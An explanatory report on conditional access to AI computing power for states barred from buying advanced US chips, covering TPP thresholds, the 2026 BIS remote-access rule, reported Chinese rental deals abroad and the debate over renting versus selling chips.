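# Conditional access to AI computing power for states barred from buying advanced chips

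## What could an excluded state be given instead of the chips?

Under conditional access to AI computing power, the owner of advanced AI chips lets someone else use them on stated terms, checks that the user keeps to those terms, and can end the access. This policy falls between selling the chips outright and refusing to supply them. Most of the debate concerns China. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips there to keep its lead in AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Chinese companies still want the computing power, and some have rented it abroad.

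### Chips, compute and TPP

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. A computer runs the model by combining the weights with the user's input through multiplication and addition, and advanced AI chips do this arithmetic on many numbers at once. To train a model, the developer runs examples through it and slightly adjusts the weights after each batch, for weeks or months. Answering a single query takes far less work, but a popular service gets millions of queries a day. Compute is the computing power used to train models and answer queries.

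A single chip is not enough to train or run a large AI model. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can do at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. In practice a developer might get 40% of that, or roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take one H100 nearly 8,000 years, while 20,000 of them would finish in a little under five months. Running the finished model takes fewer chips. A model with a trillion weights, at 8 bits each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding one copy takes thirteen chips, and a company with millions of users needs many copies.

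US rules score chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). Multiplying by bit length keeps the score steady across number formats. At 16 bits, the H100 does about half as many operations per second, and 989 × 16 is again about 15,800.

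The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023), which runs US export controls, adopted this measure in October 2023 and set the main threshold at 4,800. An H100 scores more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls under the strictest control if its performance density, meaning TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, reaches 5.92. BIS added the density test because a buyer could otherwise have gotten the same computing power by ordering more chips of a smaller size.

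The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual scores, according to regulation text that CustomsMobile reproduces, so a thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. TPP measures speed, so a cap on it limits how much computing power a customer can use at one time but not how much computation they can do in total. A customer who keeps the same thousand chips for a year instead of a month gets twelve times the computation under the same cap.

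### The excluded states

An excluded state is one whose companies cannot buy advanced US AI chips without a license that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually refuses or tightly limits. In practice, these are the countries in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, plus Macau. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, which takes its D:5 entries from State Department embargo notices, lists Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Venezuela. *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick, includes China, Afghanistan and Nicaragua among its examples of embargoed states. Hong Kong counts as part of China for these purposes, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

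Because the list is about arms, it can change for reasons unrelated to AI. Cambodia left it after the White House lifted the arms embargo in October 2025, and the following February the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) amended its regulations to match.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, citing China's military modernization and surveillance. A year later, it pointed to credible reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in data centers abroad. From November 17, 2023, it therefore required a license to sell the chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company was located. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended license requirements for chips worldwide and added controls on the weights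 of certain advanced closed models. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The exclusion is partial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under the conditions published in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what goes to customers in the United States, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized parties from accessing the chips over a network.

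### Three forms of conditional access

Conditional access is use of advanced compute that someone grants on stated terms, checks, and can withdraw. An arrangement that lacks any of these elements is not conditional access, even if the contract lists many conditions. Companies will usually use the compute, so "giving access to a state" is shorthand for giving it to companies covered by that state's exclusion.

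Rented compute is the most familiar form. The chips stay in a data center that someone else runs, and the customer sends in code and data over a network and gets back the results. This is called remote access, or cloud access. The host is the company that runs the data center, together with the state whose law governs it. Before opening an account, the host runs a know-your-customer (KYC) check on who the customer is, who owns it and what it is buying. Because the host keeps the machines, it can cut a customer off by closing the account.

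A supplier could also send chips to the excluded state itself, on condition that the chips report what they run. Through a process called attestation, each chip would issue a signed statement identifying itself and the software it has loaded, and an outsider could check the signature. Access is harder to withdraw here because the state has the hardware. The supplier could build the chips to stop working unless they regularly receive new permission from outside. Otherwise, it can withhold only future shipments, repairs and software updates.

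Another form is the usage license, which permits the use of chips for stated purposes or in stated amounts and lapses unless the grantor renews it. Renewal could depend on commitments, such as a developer's promise to test each new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A usage license does not depend on where the chips are. A government could attach one to a rented cluster in Singapore or to attesting chips in Shanghai, so a real arrangement might well combine it with either of the other forms.

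The table sets these forms beside open sale, refusal and the kind of rental that nobody checks.

| Arrangement | Where the chip sits | Who controls it | What is checked | What can be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sale | Wherever the buyer likes | The buyer | Nothing after delivery | Future sales |
| Rental without checks | The host's data center | The host | Payment, and whatever the host cares to ask | The account, for the host's own commercial reasons |
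| Rented compute with checks | The host's data center | The host | The customer's identity and owners, the amount of compute, perhaps the workload (the job the chip is running) | The service itself, at once |
| Attesting chips | The excluded state's own soil | The holder, within limits built into the chip | The chip's identity and the software on it | Permission to run, if the chip needs it; otherwise new chips, repairs and updates |
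| Usage license tied to commitments | Either place | The host or the holder | Purposes, amounts and the promised conduct | The permission, on breach or at renewal |
| Refusal | Outside the excluded state | Other buyers | Exports and resales, to catch smuggling | Nothing, as there is no grant |

Withdrawing access to rented computing power affects only what a company can do in the future. A company that has trained a model in a rented data center and downloaded the weights still has the model after the host closes its account. It loses the ability to use the host's machines for its next training run or to serve users. The threat of withdrawal is therefore much stronger against a company that must answer queries every day from rented machines than against one that wanted a single training run and has finished it.

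The January 2026 license policy is closer to open sale than its list of conditions suggests. It makes the buyer responsible for checking remote users. Once the chips have arrived, BIS can penalize a breach and refuse the next license, but it cannot turn the chips off.

### Rental without checks

For years American export law let Chinese companies rent advanced chips without anyone checking who they were. This was because BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export rules. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

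The October 2022 controls covered the physical movement of chips, according to a 2023 analysis by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Access to a cloud server counted as a service, and BIS treated the customer, rather than the cloud company, as the exporter. Providers had no duty to find out where their customers were or which chips those customers could use. The only way CSET found to restrict cloud access under the existing regulations was to limit what "U.S. persons" (citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the country) do to support others, a power BIS had not used for cloud services. CSET advised against using it at that point because foreign cloud companies could take Americans off their China sales teams and keep selling there, so the restriction would have mostly hurt American companies.

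Under unchecked rental, unlike conditional access, no government had attached terms to the use, and no one had to find out who was behind the account. A government could hardly withdraw access that it did not know a company had. The two arrangements look the same to the customer. In both, an engineer in Hangzhou logs in to a machine in another country and starts a job, and the cloud company can close the account, for example over an unpaid bill.

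Officials had noticed the remote-access gap by October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in a rule issued that month, asked cloud providers for comments on possible know-your-customer requirements. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced a bill in 2025 to bring remote access under the controls, told Congress that the gap gave China "a real tool to sidestep" them, ABC News reported. BIS narrowed the gap only with its remote-access rule, in force since November 19, 2026, which requires licenses for data centers that supply large amounts of compute to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. The legality of particular older deals is less settled than this history implies, because BIS also made an assertion in that rule about earlier data centers with Chinese remote users, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable."

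### A Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia

Suppose a Chinese company fills a data center it owns near Kuala Lumpur with American chips. The chips are outside China, as they would be if rented, and the engineers using them may be in Beijing. Does the company have conditional access, or has it just bought the chips?

Before November 17, 2023, a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia could have bought controlled chips without a license. The controls then depended on where the chips were shipped, and CSET noted that even an Alibaba Cloud data center in Virginia could buy them, because nothing went to China. Since that date, the seller has needed a license because the buyer's parent is Chinese. Some exporters grew unsure of this after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved the requirement to a different part of the regulations. BIS's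 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on May 31, 2026 that the requirement had applied all along. It also allowed bona fide operators to keep using and servicing the chips they had "until further notice". Since November 2026, a seller has needed a license for Malaysia whoever the buyer is, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies.

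A license to buy chips is not conditional access, however. In ordinary rental the host is independent of the customer and can refuse to serve it, but here both belong to the same corporate group. The data center is subject to Malaysian law, but its operator answers to a parent company in China, and CSET expected the overseas data centers of Chinese cloud companies to be the most likely to fall under Chinese law. Ownership alone does not oblige the operator or the Malaysian government to tell the US government what the chips are running.

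The Malaysian data center is better understood as an indirect sale than as conditional access. The strongest reason to call it conditional access is the phrase "until further notice". BIS could presumably give notice, and American suppliers would then stop servicing the machines, which would hurt over time. But the chips would keep working in the meantime, possibly for years, and nobody would have been checking the workloads that might prompt such an order. A license could turn the sale into conditional access only by adding continuing checks, such as attestation, and a way to stop the chips.

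The answer changes if a Malaysian or American company owns and runs the machines and the Chinese company only rents time on them. The operator can then monitor how the machines are used and cut off the service. If the terms oblige it to do so, this is conditional access; otherwise it is the old unchecked rental. The chips must also stay where they are. ABC News reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. The US Justice Department is also running a criminal investigation of the company on suspicion of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Renting out a chip in Malaysia and shipping it to China are legally very different, but the customer list and invoices may look much the same, so someone has to count the chips on site to tell which has happened.

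## What does US law require before a Chinese company can rent advanced chips?

A Chinese company does not itself apply for a US license to rent advanced chips, but its supplier may have to. The remote-access rule applies to anyone who sends chips to a foreign data center or puts chips already there to a new use. They need a license if the data center will supply companies from D:5 countries or Macau with more than 12 million TPP of compute, which is about 758 H100s. The requirement does not cover smaller rentals or, on the ordinary reading of export law, rentals of any size inside the United States. Several deals that Chinese companies made before the rule were far above the threshold.

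### What Chinese companies rented before the rule

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, had secured the use of about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in Indonesia. Aivres, a US-based server maker, sold 32 racks of 72 chips each to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat, and INF Tech became the customer for the computing power. The sale needed no license under the rules BIS was then enforcing, because the buyer was not Chinese and nothing went to China.

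Tencent, the owner of WeChat, made a larger deal through Datasection, a Japanese provider. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the deal covered about 15,000 Blackwell chips and was worth $1.2 billion, or $80,000 a chip over the life of the contract. The newspaper had reported in November that Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centers. These accounts come from journalists rather than courts or regulators, but they include the companies' names and, for the two largest deals, the number of chips.

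The total is much less certain, because there are no public data on how much Southeast Asian capacity serves Chinese companies. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) estimates it from known owners and tenants. On that basis, 32% of the working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%. Garcia Herrero also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that compute rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could make up 32% in 2027. About two-thirds of that rental demand goes to Southeast Asia. If this share and the 23% are both right, the region supplies roughly 15% of the compute Chinese companies use.

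The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, differs from these deals because it is under criminal investigation in the United States over chips that may have gone to China itself. According to McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, the company is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, but such sales were lawful under BIS's old opinions.

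The affair put pressure on the Commerce Department. In early November, two people familiar with the process told reporters that the department was finishing a remote-access rule. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* presented this as a possible answer to the department's critics. The Information also reported that ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, had enabled more than $7 billion of chip sales to China. That too is an allegation about where chips went, and it isn't evidence about ordinary rental.

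### Who has to apply

BIS still controls the movement and use of hardware, but it now also considers what the hardware is for. This is legally narrower than treating remote access as an export, which is how a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describes the rule. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that the old position on cloud services still applies in part, but with a much smaller scope.

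The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer of advanced chips when the party making the transaction has "knowledge" that the chips are for a data center that will supply a large amount of compute to a company from a D:5 country or Macau. An export sends chips out of the United States, and a reexport sends them from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes their user or their use within one foreign country, and can happen without the chips being moved.

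In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid liability by never asking who the tenant will be. BIS also requires chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by persons in the listed countries. This legal duty is new for remote access.

If the INF Tech deal were made today, Aivres would need a license to sell the racks to Indosat, provided it knew they were for INF Tech's use. If Indosat bought the racks for someone else and took on INF Tech later, Indosat would need the license. Putting a middleman between Indosat and INF Tech would not remove the requirement, because the rule covers compute supplied directly or indirectly. Using a Singapore subsidiary would not remove it either, because the rule depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered.

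The control covers advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Export law normally exempts a foreign-made product if American components make up a small enough share of its value. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS removed that exemption here, so a server built in Taiwan with American chips is still controlled, no matter how small a share of its value those chips make up.

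### The threshold and linked data centers

BIS counts more than 12 million aggregate TPP as a significant volume of compute. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, meaning that their operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. If linked data centers weren't counted together, a host could split a large cluster among several buildings and keep each one just below the threshold.

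It is less clear whether a host should add together the compute it supplies to different customers. BIS's explanation refers to compute supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster write of compute supplied to "companies". If a host rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese startups in the same building, each startup has about 7.9 million TPP, well under the threshold, but together they have 15.8 million. A cautious host would count them together. Morrison Foerster call the threshold and the method of adding up compute key issues for public comment, which is open until January 19, 2027.

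A Chinese company could also rent from several hosts whose data centers are not connected to one another. This works well for answering queries, because each query goes to one copy of the model and the copies do not need to communicate. Ten separate data centers with 757 H100s each could run a large service. Training is harder to divide because the chips must constantly exchange their adjustments to the model's weights, and if a host connected its sites for this purpose, that would count as linking them.

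The customer might instead be able to connect chips rented from separate hosts. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind used a method called DiLoCo to train small language models, each across separate groups of chips that exchanged updates only once every few hundred steps. Using such a method across three unrelated hosts would give the customer something close to a linked system, possibly without any of the hosts knowing.

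### New tenants and old ones

Suppose a Malaysian host buys chips for a local bank, the bank leaves after two years, and Alibaba asks to rent the chips. The host needs a license before it can supply Alibaba above the threshold, even though the chips haven't moved, because the change of use is an in-country transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies to whoever holds the chips at that point, including a company that had no part in the original sale.

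Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. A pending application is not enough, and those that continue without a license after that date "face future export restrictions." A 1995 executive order allows US agencies up to 90 days to resolve an application, so a data center that applied on the first day could still be waiting at the deadline.

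The penalty BIS chose for these hosts is to stop them from buying the next generation of chips. It cannot switch off the chips they already have, so the threat matters a great deal to a growing cloud company but very little to one that planned to run its current chips until they wore out.

BIS gave chips in transit a shorter grace period. Qualifying shipments that were on their way on November 19 have until December 21, 2026, to arrive, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

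### The exemption for recommender systems

Online shops and social media companies use recommender systems to choose which products or videos to show each person. Data centers can supply Chinese companies with any amount of compute for commercial recommender systems without the new license. BIS exempts these systems because they "do not pose the same national security threat" as advanced AI models.

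This exemption could matter a lot to ByteDance, whose main products depend on recommendation systems. Garcia Herrero thinks the company's data centers in Finland may fall within the rule's scope, and whether they need a license may depend partly on what their chips are used for.

The exemption is also the only part of the rule that depends on the workload. A host can count chips and look up a customer's parent company without seeing any of the customer's work. To rely on the exemption, though, it needs some basis for believing that the customer is using the chips to rank videos and not to train a chatbot. The same chips can do both, and the customer can switch from one use to the other by loading different software. In principle, a host that accepted the customer's word in good faith could have a training cluster in its building within months. A false assurance is easy to give, so the exemption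 will be only as reliable as the host's means of checking what the customer says.

### Five more countries

BIS also added a license requirement for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. It considers these countries to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, which means sending the chips on to a forbidden destination. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if BIS receives monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

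The two requirements are independent. An American cloud company can receive chips for its data center in Malaysia without a license for the destination. To rent 1,000 H100s there to ByteDance for model training, it needs a license for the use, as a Malaysian company would. A Malaysian company needs a license for the destination even if it serves only Malaysian hospitals.

The case for singling out these countries rests partly on trade statistics. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Part of the gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them. A server that travels from Taiwan through Malaysia to China therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in Chinese data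 and an export to Malaysia in Taiwanese data. The figures also include ordinary servers, which anyone may ship to China.

Nanos and colleagues have better evidence from prices. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. They conclude that a meaningful share were AI servers, and say their wider data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reaching China. The prices make large-scale diversion likely, but they don't identify who sent the servers or establish the total, which depends on private sources.

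BIS has also warned the governments concerned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. It could also put individual companies on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license for American goods. Malaysia and Singapore therefore have reasons of their own to find out who is renting which chips.

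### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the 12 million threshold. A Blackwell chip has a TPP of about 36,000. Nvidia sells these chips in a rack called the GB200 NVL72, which holds 72 and has a TPP of about 2.6 million, so it takes five racks to exceed the threshold. Garcia Herrero says the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center.

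The number of operations a customer can do at the threshold depends on time, the number format and the share of the chips' peak speed that the software achieves. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second (12 million divided by 16), or 7.5 × 10^17. A developer who achieves 40% of that speed for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) does 2.3 × 10^24 operations. At 8 bits the peak speed doubles, so the total at 40% is 4.7 × 10^24.

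The table applies the same calculation to the two reported deals, counting 36,000 TPP for each Blackwell chip and assuming one customer uses the whole cluster.

| Cluster | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold | Operations in 90 days, 16-bit | Operations in 90 days, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 757 H100s | 12.0 million | 1.0 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| Four GB200 racks (288 chips) | 10.4 million | 0.9 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
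| INF Tech in Indonesia (32 racks) | 83 million | 7 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| Tencent in Japan (15,000 chips) | 540 million | 45 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26 |

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful comparison because its Chinese developer published the details of the training run in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion of its weights for each word fragment, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion fragments. Training takes about six operations per active weight per fragment, so the run needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. In theory, a customer at the threshold could perform that many operations in 63 days using 8-bit arithmetic.

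In practice it would take longer. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic at 8 bits and still needed 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. The chips therefore averaged about 17% of their peak 8-bit speed. At that pace, 757 chips would finish in about five months. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, 2.7 times the threshold, and finished in about two months.

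So the threshold would not have prevented DeepSeek-V3, which startled the American industry. It would have delayed the final run by about three months and probably also slowed the earlier experiments, which DeepSeek left out of its count. A much larger run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years at the threshold with 16-bit arithmetic, or more than five with 8-bit, and by then the model would be obsolete. Tencent's reported cluster could do the same work in about three months.

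The limit is less severe for a company that wants to run a finished model. Each copy of a trillion-weight model needs thirteen H100s, so 757 chips can hold 58 copies. That could support a modest commercial service, and each additional host could supply the same number of chips. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so the same number of H200s could hold more copies without bringing the host closer to the threshold.

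### Why a fixed threshold permits better models each year

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modeling had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that pace, a fixed amount of compute becomes nearly three times as effective after one year and about 23 times after three. A training run of 2.3 × 10^24 operations in late 2029 would achieve what took about 5 × 10^25 in late 2026. The past rate is uncertain and future progress could be faster or slower, but the compute needed has fallen throughout the period.

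A customer can also get more operations per second from the same TPP by using shorter number formats. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the rate, and moving to 4-bit doubles it again. Shorter numbers are less precise, so useful training increases by less than raw operations do. A company can also download a strong open-weight model and train it further, which takes little compute compared with training one from scratch.

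A chip with twice the TPP uses twice as much of the allowance, so better chips do not loosen the limit in the same way. They make compliant clusters smaller and cheaper but no faster.

Whether this is a defect depends on the limit's purpose. A fixed threshold may work well for keeping American companies ahead, because the largest American clusters keep growing while a compliant Chinese rental stays the same size. But BIS also justifies the limit on the grounds that advanced models could help to develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Such models would be just as dangerous if American companies had better ones, so BIS would have to lower the threshold as methods improved.

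Hosts in Southeast Asia will probably face commercial pressure to seek a limit higher than four racks. In the 1990s the United States limited computer exports by speed, and successive presidents raised the limit because ordinary machines kept exceeding it. The hosts will be able to make the same complaint about the four-rack limit.

### Will BIS grant any licenses?

BIS will review applications for data center licenses "on a case-by-case basis," meaning it will judge each application on its merits, without a presumption of approval or denial. This policy is less strict than the presumption of denial that BIS has applied to many chip exports to China.

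Case-by-case review allows conditional access because BIS can attach conditions to a license and can suspend or revoke it. For example, BIS could allow a host in Japan to supply a Chinese company with 30 million TPP for drug research, require monthly usage records, and end the permission if the records stopped. Such a license would satisfy all the elements of conditional access.

However, a host cannot tell from the phrase "case-by-case review" what it must offer. The January 2026 policy on selling certain chips to China also uses case-by-case review, but BIS published conditions with it in the Federal Register. These include the cap on volume, the screening of remote users, and a requirement that making the chips for China not divert foundry capacity from similar or more advanced chips for American users. An exporter can judge its chances from that list, and a cloud company with a Chinese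 tenant needs something comparable, whether from the rule's detailed provisions, later guidance or the pattern of licenses BIS grants.

There is reason to expect BIS to refuse applications for anything that looks like training. It says the restrictions will "undermine" the ability of companies from the listed countries to train advanced models on American chips, and it would be odd for BIS to license what the rule is meant to prevent. Applications to run existing models, or to do scientific computing without a language model, may be more likely to succeed.

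Licensing decisions may depend as much on politics as on the merits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. (The government now uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. If those offices also influence licensing, decisions could follow the state of relations with China. Garcia Herrero expects much to depend on US-China talks, in which Beijing can use its dominance of rare earths as leverage, before the two countries' trade truce ends on January 10, 2027.

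For now, the rule allows BIS to grant conditional access but does not commit it to granting any. For a company planning a data center, that is close to a ban, because no bank will lend hundreds of millions of dollars against a Chinese tenant when nobody can predict the terms of the license. The first approvals for Chinese tenants, which Garcia Herrero lists among the signs to watch, would change this more than any policy statement.

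### Data centers in the United States

The remote-access rule does not appear to cover data centers in the United States. Its license requirement applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. When a company in Virginia buys chips from a supplier in California, the chips stay in the country, so the sale is not an export. It is not a reexport or an in-country transfer either, because export law defines the first as a shipment between two foreign countries and the second as a change within a foreign country. BIS refers to data centers "wherever located", but that phrase only describes where controlled chips might end up. The requirement still applies only if there is a controlled transaction.

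Nanos and colleagues read the law the same way. After the rule took effect, they wrote that Chinese companies could still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Tencent's provider needs a license to continue supplying 15,000 Blackwell chips from Japan, while an American provider could apparently rent Tencent the same number in Virginia without one. Tencent could do the same training run in either place and download the same model at the end. BIS also used the rule to remove the export classification that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for model weights, so there is no longer a special control on them.

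If Chinese companies are going to rent advanced chips at all, there is some case for letting them do so in the United States. An American host is subject to American courts, and the government can demand its records or order it to stop far more easily than it could with a host in Osaka. That is a reason to require checks on these rentals, but the remote-access rule requires none. For a Chinese company that rents in the United States, this part of the law is still much as it was in 2009.

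The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, could close the gap. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind BIS's powers, so that the government could control remote access to restricted technology as well as exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS could then regulate remote logins, including one from Beijing to a server in Virginia, without having to find a shipment or a change of use. It could also regulate access through a foreign host that had bought all its chips years ago.

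The act would also strengthen the legal basis for the existing rule. A host that lost a large contract might argue in court that BIS needed new authority from Congress to depart from its 2009 and 2014 opinions. A statute that explicitly covered remote access would weaken that argument considerably.

The bill would leave BIS to decide how to use the power it gives the government, so the same law could support a complete ban or a system of licensed and monitored rental. It is not yet law, and on December 4, 2026, Nanos and colleagues still listed it as pending. The House passed it by a large majority with support from both parties, but the Senate has to pass it too, and an earlier version that the House approved in 2024 expired without a Senate vote.

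### The first weeks of the rule

Suppliers have pulled back further than the rule requires. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz cited by Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. The rule requires only a license for these shipments and exempts American-owned buyers, but companies have stopped these shipments completely as a precaution because they do not yet know how BIS will treat them.

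SemiAnalysis tracks $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That is about ten times the value of the Tencent deal. Some of the delayed business could return if BIS grants licenses, so the full amount is not necessarily lost.

Rents for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, were falling by November 25, and Asian data centers were looking for American customers to take the capacity (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*). Deals in Japan are under review, according to Garcia Herrero. Japan is not one of the five added countries, but the license requirement for Chinese tenants still applies there.

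Southeast Asian data center landlords cannot easily wait. Garcia Herrero found that companies build only 16% of the region's data centers for their own use, compared with 48% of live capacity in the United States. The rest belong to landlords who depend on tenants and have financed construction mainly with bank loans. Banks have reportedly paused loans for projects with Chinese tenants. If American companies take over the space, the landlords will recover and the compute will go to Chinese developers' competitors. Otherwise, the landlords will have a strong reason to apply for licenses and to offer BIS whatever checks might persuade it to grant them.

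## Why rent computing power rather than sell the chips or refuse both?

BIS can now license a large rental to a Chinese company or refuse it, so it has to decide whether such a rental could ever be in America's interest. Fifteen months before the remote-access rule, RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) argued that American cloud companies should keep the chips and rent out their computing power instead. President Trump had just announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from Chinese sales of the H20, a chip made for that market.

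The argument for renting has five premises. The host can stop access at any time. It can find out who its customers are. Customers find it harder to pass on rented computing power than chips they own. Both cloud companies and chipmakers earn money. Every renewal gives the United States a chance to bargain.

Some critics would refuse both sales and rentals, because a rented chip trains the same model as a purchased one. Others would sell the chips, because sales bring in money for American companies and take customers from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

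### Controls on chips and controls on the cloud

Much of the argument dates to December 2023, when BIS was collecting comments on cloud access. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) compared what a government can control when a company sells a chip with what it can control when the company rents one out.

| What the government wants to control | Sold chips | Rented computing power |
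|---|---|---|
| Which countries get access | The first destination, but not where the chips go next | Yes, if the host checks its end users well enough |
| Who uses it | Only the first buyer | Possible, if the host keeps verifying identities |
| What they use it for | Nothing, with present chips | Possible in part, because the host sees how much compute each customer uses |
| Changes after the deal | Nothing, with present chips | The host can reduce or stop the service at any time |

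ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* also argues that Commerce banned high-end chips for the whole of China because it could not tell who was using them there, whereas a cloud company can distinguish between customers. Heim and Egan say only that control over users and uses is "possible". Such control depends on customer checks that no law required at the time, and the amount of compute a customer uses shows the size of a project better than its purpose.

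A host can close a customer's account, but the customer keeps any model it has finished training. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes the resulting view that it is inconsistent to ban selling a chip to a company while letting that company use it over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security similarly says the remote-access rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls through data centers in third countries.

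Chips that a country buys in small lots accumulate, and Heim and Egan point out that someone could combine them into a powerful system, whereas rented capacity never exceeds what hosts currently allow. That limit works well when a company runs a chatbot on rented machines. It works poorly when a company rents enough chips to train a strong model, because refusing the next rental would not undo what the company had already gained. Tan reports the counterargument that INF Tech's 2,300 chips could fine-tune frontier models but not train new ones. Yet at 40% of its peak speed, that cluster could do nearly five times as many operations in 90 days as were needed to train DeepSeek-V3.

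Those who would refuse both are therefore right about large training runs, and the case for renting holds only if the amount of compute is capped. Heim and Egan proposed customer checks above 10^26 operations. They would have denied that much compute only to companies on the Entity List, and restricted other Chinese companies only once advanced models proved dangerous. The BIS rule goes much further, covering every company with a Chinese parent and far smaller amounts of compute.

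### Diversion and the chips left at home

There is strong evidence that sold chips end up with forbidden users. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) measures smuggling in H100-equivalents, units equal to the computing power of one H100 chip. Indictments and investigative reports point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted by the end of 2025. Epoch's median estimate is higher, at 660,000, because much smuggling goes undetected. That is roughly a third of all the compute in China, though the estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

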